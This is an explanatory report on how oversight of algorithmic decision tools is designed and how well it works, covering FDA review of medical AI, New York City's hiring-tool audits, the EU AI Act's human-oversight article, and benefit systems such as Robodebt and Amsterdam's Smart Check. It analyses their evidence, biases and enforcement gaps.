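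The great majority of AI medical devices have taken the equivalence route. A maker can get clearance by matching an older product that itself only had to match a still older one, so a device can be cleared without anyone having shown that it benefits patients.

Some medical software never goes through FDA review. Under a 2016 law, a program that advises doctors may fall outside the agency's authority if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Congress was relying on doctors to check the advice using an explanation, instead of having the regulator review the software. The experiments on explanations give little reason to be confident that doctors can do this. Separately, a sepsis warning system sold by Epic, a medical records company, reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA review. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at a Michigan hospital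 system in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A review before sale, like an audit, loses its value if the maker later changes the software. Requiring a new application for every update would discourage improvements, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the medical device.

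The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the risks. For example, the plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays might let the maker retrain it for a new brand of scanner if the new version detects at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images. A version that fails the test can't be used. The maker has to apply again to extend the program to children, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

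With 200 test images of collapsed lungs, a version whose true detection rate is only 88% still has about a one in five chance of reaching the 90% pass mark by luck. A maker that keeps testing new versions on the same images will probably get one through before long, so the plan should limit how often the maker may reuse them.

### What clinical evidence lies behind cleared devices

Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, read the public summaries for 130 FDA-authorised AI devices. For 126 of them, the summaries reported only retrospective studies, in which the maker runs the program on old records. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a reported prospective study, which follows patients while doctors use the tool. A summary may leave out evidence the agency saw, but hospitals have to choose products largely on the basis of public information.

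A later count had slightly better results. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation for about 43% of 521 authorised devices. Only 22 of the devices had been through a randomised trial. The large Swedish trial of breast screening shows that such trials are possible, but it is an exception.

Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that it learns of. This works better for a pump that stops than for a program that misses slightly too many tumours, because nobody could notice that fault by looking at one patient. Tinglong Dai and colleagues found in 2025 that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them repeatedly, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The agency and the makers do find faults, but often only after doctors have started using the product.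 The other 890 devices could have avoided recall because they work well or because nobody has checked them.

### Tutt's proposal for a general regulator

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that Congress extend this pattern to other software. He reasoned that people can't easily predict what a learned program will do or explain afterwards why it failed. Someone harmed by one may be unable to prove the cause, so lawsuits may come only after the program has harmed many others, or not at all. Drugs once posed a similar problem. In 1937 an American firm sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. Congress responded by requiring firms to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

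The agency Tutt proposes would sort programs by how predictable and explainable they are, from programs that follow fixed instructions to machines that improve themselves. It would set standards for testing and performance, and could require firms to disclose information about their products. Only the most dangerous programs would need approval before sale.

One objection to creating a new regulator is that it would have to learn about fields that existing agencies already know, as banking agencies know lending. Tutt answers that few people understand machine learning, and that spreading them across agencies leaves each with a few experts and a partial view. That is a fair point about staffing, but it supports a shared technical office just as well as a new regulator.

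The objection that a model is not much like a drug is harder to answer. A pill has broadly similar effects in Ohio and Texas, but the effects of a risk score depend on the local population, the cut-off that officials choose and what staff do with the result, so approving the product gives much less assurance about how it will work in a particular place. Wu and colleagues found this problem even in medicine, where a program for detecting collapsed lungs did markedly worse at hospitals other than the one where they had trained it. The agency would have to approve particular uses, which far outnumber products.

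Drug regulators can also usually agree on what to count, such as deaths or days in hospital. For a credit model, they would have to count wrongful refusals too, which is much harder. Approval costs money, which favours large firms over new ones. Tutt's plan to reserve approval for dangerous programs would reduce this cost, but only if the agency can tell in advance which programs are dangerous.

Congress has not created the agency.

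### Hiring: one published ratio

New York City's rules for hiring tools are much lighter. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

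The auditor reports an impact ratio for each racial group, each sex, and combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. That just meets the four-fifths rule, the 80% minimum that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result.

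For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and five of each score above it. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0. The published ratio would still be 1.0 if the employer interviewed only the top four scorers and all four were men.

Pooling can hide just as much, and the law lets auditors combine data from several jobs and employers. Imagine two jobs, each with 100 white and 100 Black applicants:

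| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.8 |

The pooled ratio just meets the four-fifths rule, though Job 1 fails it badly.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about four million applications from 2018 to 2022, before the New York law took effect. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored people on how they played online games. The vendor had tried to remove bias from every model. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were analyzed separately, about 82 of the 772 with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

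They also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got a rejection recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. An audit of selection rates at one employer can't detect this, because each employer sees only its own rejection.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. Both figures can be true because each audit contains many ratios, and a single one below 0.8 places the audit in the 53%.

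In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the reported ratios. Say a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and the ratio 0.6. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be about 1.27. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers don't think the extremes are likely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still too high to treat the published figures as proof that the tools are fair.

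Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so those scores can't reveal anything about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the rules, which largely let auditors decide how to access the system and what evidence to collect.

### Few audits and little enforcement

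Most employers appear to publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The rest may not have broken the law. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and one that claims to give the score and the interview equal weight is exempt. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell an exempt employer from one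 that is ignoring the law.

New York City could ask employers about their hiring tools, but it has mostly waited for complaints. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. All 32 were known to have published an audit of their hiring tools, so even a perfect review would have missed employers that published nothing.

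The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement, but relying on complaints is clearly a weakness. A rejected applicant can hardly complain about a tool if the employer never told her it used one.

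Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. New York State also added disparate impact to its employment law in December 2025, so a rejected applicant might use a low published ratio as evidence in court. This gives a low ratio consequences that it doesn't have under the city's law, but it also gives employers another reason to claim an exemption.

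### Comparing the designs

| | Credit models | Medical software | Hiring tools in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Losses to the bank; under separate laws, discrimination | Injury to patients | Discrimination by race or sex |
| Who examines | The bank's validators, then government examiners | The FDA | An auditor hired by the employer |
| What they see | The model and its records, with gaps for bought models | The maker's documents and test results | Selection or scoring rates, and whatever else the auditor obtains |
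| When | Normally before first use, then regularly | Before sale, then mainly through reports of harm | Within a year before use |
| If the system does badly | The bank should fix it; supervisors can act on unsafe or unlawful practices | The FDA can refuse permission, and the maker may have to recall it | Nothing under the city's law |

Only the FDA routinely requires a firm to produce evidence before selling a product. This gives the firm a strong reason to run tests, but the tests often use old records, and the agency can't easily follow what happens in each hospital. The bank guidance covers the whole life of a model and focuses mainly on the bank's own losses. New York's ratio measures the harm the law addresses, but the data are often too poor to do this well.

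Nobody has shown by direct comparison that oversight prevents harm in credit, medicine or hiring. The FDA refuses some products and has others withdrawn, which probably spares some patients, but there is no similar group of hospitals without the FDA to compare with. For hiring, researchers could compare employers inside and outside New York City before and after July 2023 if they had selection rates from both groups. But employers outside the city don't have to publish these rates, and employers inside it rarely do.

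New York's design looks worst in the published research, partly because it is the easiest to study. Gerchick and colleagues could find pooled data and random scores because the audits were on public websites. A bank's validation report might contain similar faults, but only the bank and its examiners would know about them.

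## How is oversight designed for courts, benefits and other public decisions?

When a government agency uses a program to help make decisions about citizens, the usual safeguard is an official who sees the output and may override it. This safeguard is easy to write into law and sounds reassuring. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds it throughout recent American policy on AI in government, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

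### Ben Green's objections and his alternative

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for human input that is "meaningful".

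Green objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. The experiments and field studies mostly support him, but the Allegheny hotline workers resisted wrong scores, so he isn't right about every workplace.

He also objects that the requirement makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can adopt a risk score with known faults because an official is supposed to catch them. If she doesn't, the agency and the vendor can both blame her. This objection holds even if some officials are good at catching mistakes, because an agency that merely points to its staff hasn't shown that they are good at it.

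Green would therefore shift the burden to the agency, in two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the tool without approval.

Test results can overstate the value of caseworkers' review if wrong recommendations are more common in the test than in real cases. Suppose an agency tests its caseworkers by adding 50 wrong recommendations and 200 right ones to their queue, and they override 20 of the wrong ones (40%) and ten of the right ones (5%). If the tool is wrong in only 10% of real cases, 1,000 cases would contain 100 wrong recommendations and 900 right ones. At the same override rates, the caseworkers would correct 40 mistakes and add 45. The agency would make five fewer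 mistakes without their review, though the review could still be worthwhile if the mistakes it corrects are worse than the ones it adds.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU has chosen a more detailed version of the human safeguard. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

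- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. The operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But where this rule would be disproportionate, national or EU law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely to want such a system.

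Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what overseers are able to do, but doesn't require anyone to show that they catch mistakes. The duty to keep them aware of automation bias is especially weak, because a warning on the screen might satisfy it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on the maker, when over-reliance is caused by both the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A software firm can't control a caseworker's caseload, for example. A separate article requires operators to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no caseload limit.

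Regulators will also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which require far more resources and have to fit each setting. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on applying Article 14, although the delayed rules don't take effect until December 2027. Inspectors with many systems to cover will be tempted to use checklists, but they would learn much more from a test like the one with 250 cases. An agency could run such a test in a few days if it already had cases with known answers.

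### Written warnings to judges

American courts have tried warning judges about the risk scores they use. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State v. Loomis*, but it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons for the sentence.

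The court also ordered that any report containing a COMPAS score include written warnings. They tell the judge that:

- the maker keeps the weights secret;
- the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular person as dangerous;
- some studies have asked whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders;
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population;
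- its makers didn't develop it for sentencing.

These statements give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to correct it. If she takes the warning about minority offenders seriously, she still doesn't know whether to subtract one point or three, or whether the score of the defendant in front of her is wrong. If she discounts every score equally, any difference between groups remains.

No one seems to have published a comparison of Wisconsin sentences with and without the *Loomis* warnings, so their effect is unknown. The information that helped people in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues included the model's approval rates for men and women. Local error rates for each group would give a judge similar information, but the *Loomis* warnings contain no figures.

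### Two unlawful benefit systems

Courts can also rule on the system itself. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records about work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the matches before anyone was reported as a risk, but in February 2020 a court in The Hague still held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

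The government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, saying that people would adapt their behaviour to it. The judges couldn't check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated against poor and migrant neighbourhoods. They held that a law allowing such a large intrusion needed stronger safeguards and more openness than this one had, without finding that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

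Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, would have been much easier to understand. It compared the income that benefit recipients reported every two weeks with their annual income from tax records. When the figures didn't match, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every two-week period.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. Her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. Under Robodebt, she would be treated as having earned that amount in each fortnight for which she had correctly reported no income, and she would be told to repay money unless she could prove otherwise.

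The calculation was a single division that anyone could have read in the code, and a letter saying "we averaged your income" would have explained it accurately. But the law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. It would have been just as unlawful for an officer to do the same calculation by hand.

Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme started. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against averaging in individual cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the program. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from them. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. By then it had unlawfully collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. It agreed to repay the money, and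 in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The tribunal reached the right decision for each successful appellant, but it couldn't stop the scheme. Suspending the scheme in 2017 would have spared many people a false debt, and an overseer with the power to do that wouldn't have needed to know anything about computers.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures from the beginning. A caseworker there checked each welfare application and could send it to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began developing a model called Smart Check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

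According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The developers also chose a type of model that people can read.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the project's effect on privacy and human rights. One employee was to check each flagged application, another to investigate it and a third to make the decision. Staff also received training about automation bias.

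Only the Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, refused its support. Its criticism persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the Council called for an end to the experiment, which it said was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

#### Measuring bias

The city had to decide what a fair model would do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out several measures for the first version of the model:

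| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. These results are compatible because, in the data, a larger share of non-Dutch applicants was labelled as worth investigating. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally can't produce equal results for them on every measure.

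Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is defensible and the city made it openly, but the measure still depends on the labels, which came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, partly from subjective judgement.

The city first ran the model on recent applications and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

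To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that hadn't, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap on the city's chosen measure but widened a gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tested for.

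#### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others.

The cut-off probably caused part of the problem. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so a cut-off that suited the training data would flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the cut-off, but finds the change in bias harder to explain.

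Chance might explain some of it. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of unequal treatment if there were more wrong flags in total. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, as Lighthouse believes, the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier results.

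The project manager wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023, saying he couldn't have justified continuing with a biased model.

The city discovered this result by deciding in advance what to measure and then measuring it on real applications. The approvals, the readable model and the impact assessments had not predicted it. The city was also willing to stop, so its approach was close to the first stage of Green's proposal. The second stage was missing, because the city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin and never voted on it. The Participation Council had objected to scoring applicants at all, an objection that a better bias test would not have answered.

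### Examining the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, whose four stages of review appeared at the start, bases its method on English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision usually examines how she made it, not whether the result was right. The court checks whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and made the decision herself instead of leaving it to someone else.

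A court can review a decision made with a learned model without understanding the model's arithmetic. It can examine which facts the developers selected, what data they trained the model on, what staff entered for the applicant and how much staff relied on the output. Robodebt would have failed such a review quickly, because average annual income doesn't accurately show what a person earned in a particular fortnight.

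The court needs records for this, including early ones such as risk assessments and the supplier's promises. Cobbe, Lee and Singh want records that suit whoever will examine them, and they warn against keeping everything because too many documents can hide the important ones. But a written legal warning about Robodebt did no good while the only people who read it were free to ignore it.

#### Impact assessments

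Canada requires federal departments to assess an automated decision system before using it. Officials answer a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected and the data, and their answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Higher levels also require stricter peer review and fuller explanations. The department must publish the assessment.

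This matches the safeguards to the stakes, but the department scores itself. Good answers about precautions lower the score, so a system that starts at 55% of the maximum can fall below 50%. That moves it from the third level to the second, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The lower score may reflect real precautions or only a good description of them.

Compliance is also hard to judge. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden and her colleagues catalogued about 300 uses of automated tools across the federal government, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those tools don't make or support decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show how many violations there were. As with New York's hiring audits, outsiders can't tell which missing assessments were required.

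#### Public registers

People need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it, and a register lets them find out. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 entries in January 2025.

A register entry can also be out of date or one-sided. The Algorithm Register's entry for Smart Check, edited in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the old process did and picks out applications better than staff can. The entry omits the pilot's results, which contradicted the second claim and cast serious doubt on the first. A resident who relied on it would think the city had dropped a system that worked. Registers would be more useful if agencies had to add the results of every trial, especially poor results.

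#### Contract terms

An agency that buys a system has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* cites the case of an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how a program had calculated a rent subsidy, because the software belonged to an outside firm. Houston's teachers had the same problem. An agency can prevent this problem by making the vendor agree in advance to supply test results, allow audits and help explain individual decisions.

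Amsterdam drew up standard contract clauses of this kind in 2020, and the EU has since published model clauses based on them. The clauses let the city share information about how the vendor built the system, while an auditor may examine the code and model in confidence. This deals with much of the trade secrecy problem at little cost. But a small town that needs a dominant vendor's product may not be able to insist on such clauses, and there is little research on how often agencies use their audit rights. Amsterdam didn't need these clauses for Smart Check because it built the system itself.

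### Time, authority and dull work

Recent research has paid more attention to the overseer's job. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) say an overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts this account.

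People who oversee automated decisions often lack the power to change them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of British school exams in 2020, when the exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades after the pandemic closed schools. About 40% of results came out below the teachers' predictions. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied. The government abandoned the grades within days because of public anger. The paper also recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the operator should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. That seems wise, since the operator then has to make the recommendations safe enough to use even when nobody checks them.

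Of the things overseers need, time is the simplest to measure. Green, who teaches at the Ford School, told the *Financial Times* that overseers work to tight schedules with many cases to review (Ford School, 2025). Faas, Kerstan and colleagues reproduced this time pressure in workshops with four groups of three. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or on the system's known weaknesses.

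People can lose motivation even when they have time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. The developers updated the assistant with the corrections only once. A better interface let the tutors choose which conversations to review and share examples with each other. They liked these changes but still doubted that their work mattered.

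The study included only eight tutors, so it can't show how thousands of caseworkers would behave, and it measured the tutors' experience of the job rather than how many errors they caught. Still, an agency could easily tell its staff what happened after each override, and it would also be collecting the evidence that Green wants.

### What the safeguards cost

The staff time needed for human review grows with the number of cases. An official who spends ten minutes on each of 10,000 recommendations a year needs about 1,670 hours, roughly a full-time job. At 15 seconds each, she would need only about 42 hours, but she would be unlikely to notice much. An agency could instead have staff thoroughly examine a random sample, together with the cases most likely to be wrong. The random sample would also let the agency estimate the error rate, which hurried checks of every case would not.

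Testing a system before full use costs a fixed amount. Amsterdam estimated that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The city got no working system, but it avoided investigating thousands more people with a model it couldn't defend. Robodebt's refunds were more than 800 times what Amsterdam spent, before any compensation. The difference is large enough to suggest that a trial is worth the money, although a national scheme that ran for years isn't comparable with one city's pilot. Preventing Robodebt would have cost even less than a trial, because the government already had the legal advice.

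Assessments, registers and contract terms cost even less and make problems easier to find, but there is hardly any evidence that they have reduced the number of wrong decisions. Green's approach is stronger in theory but has almost no track record, because few governments have asked for proof that human oversight works before adopting a tool.

Stopping a system also has a downside if its replacement is no better. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own measurements, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.
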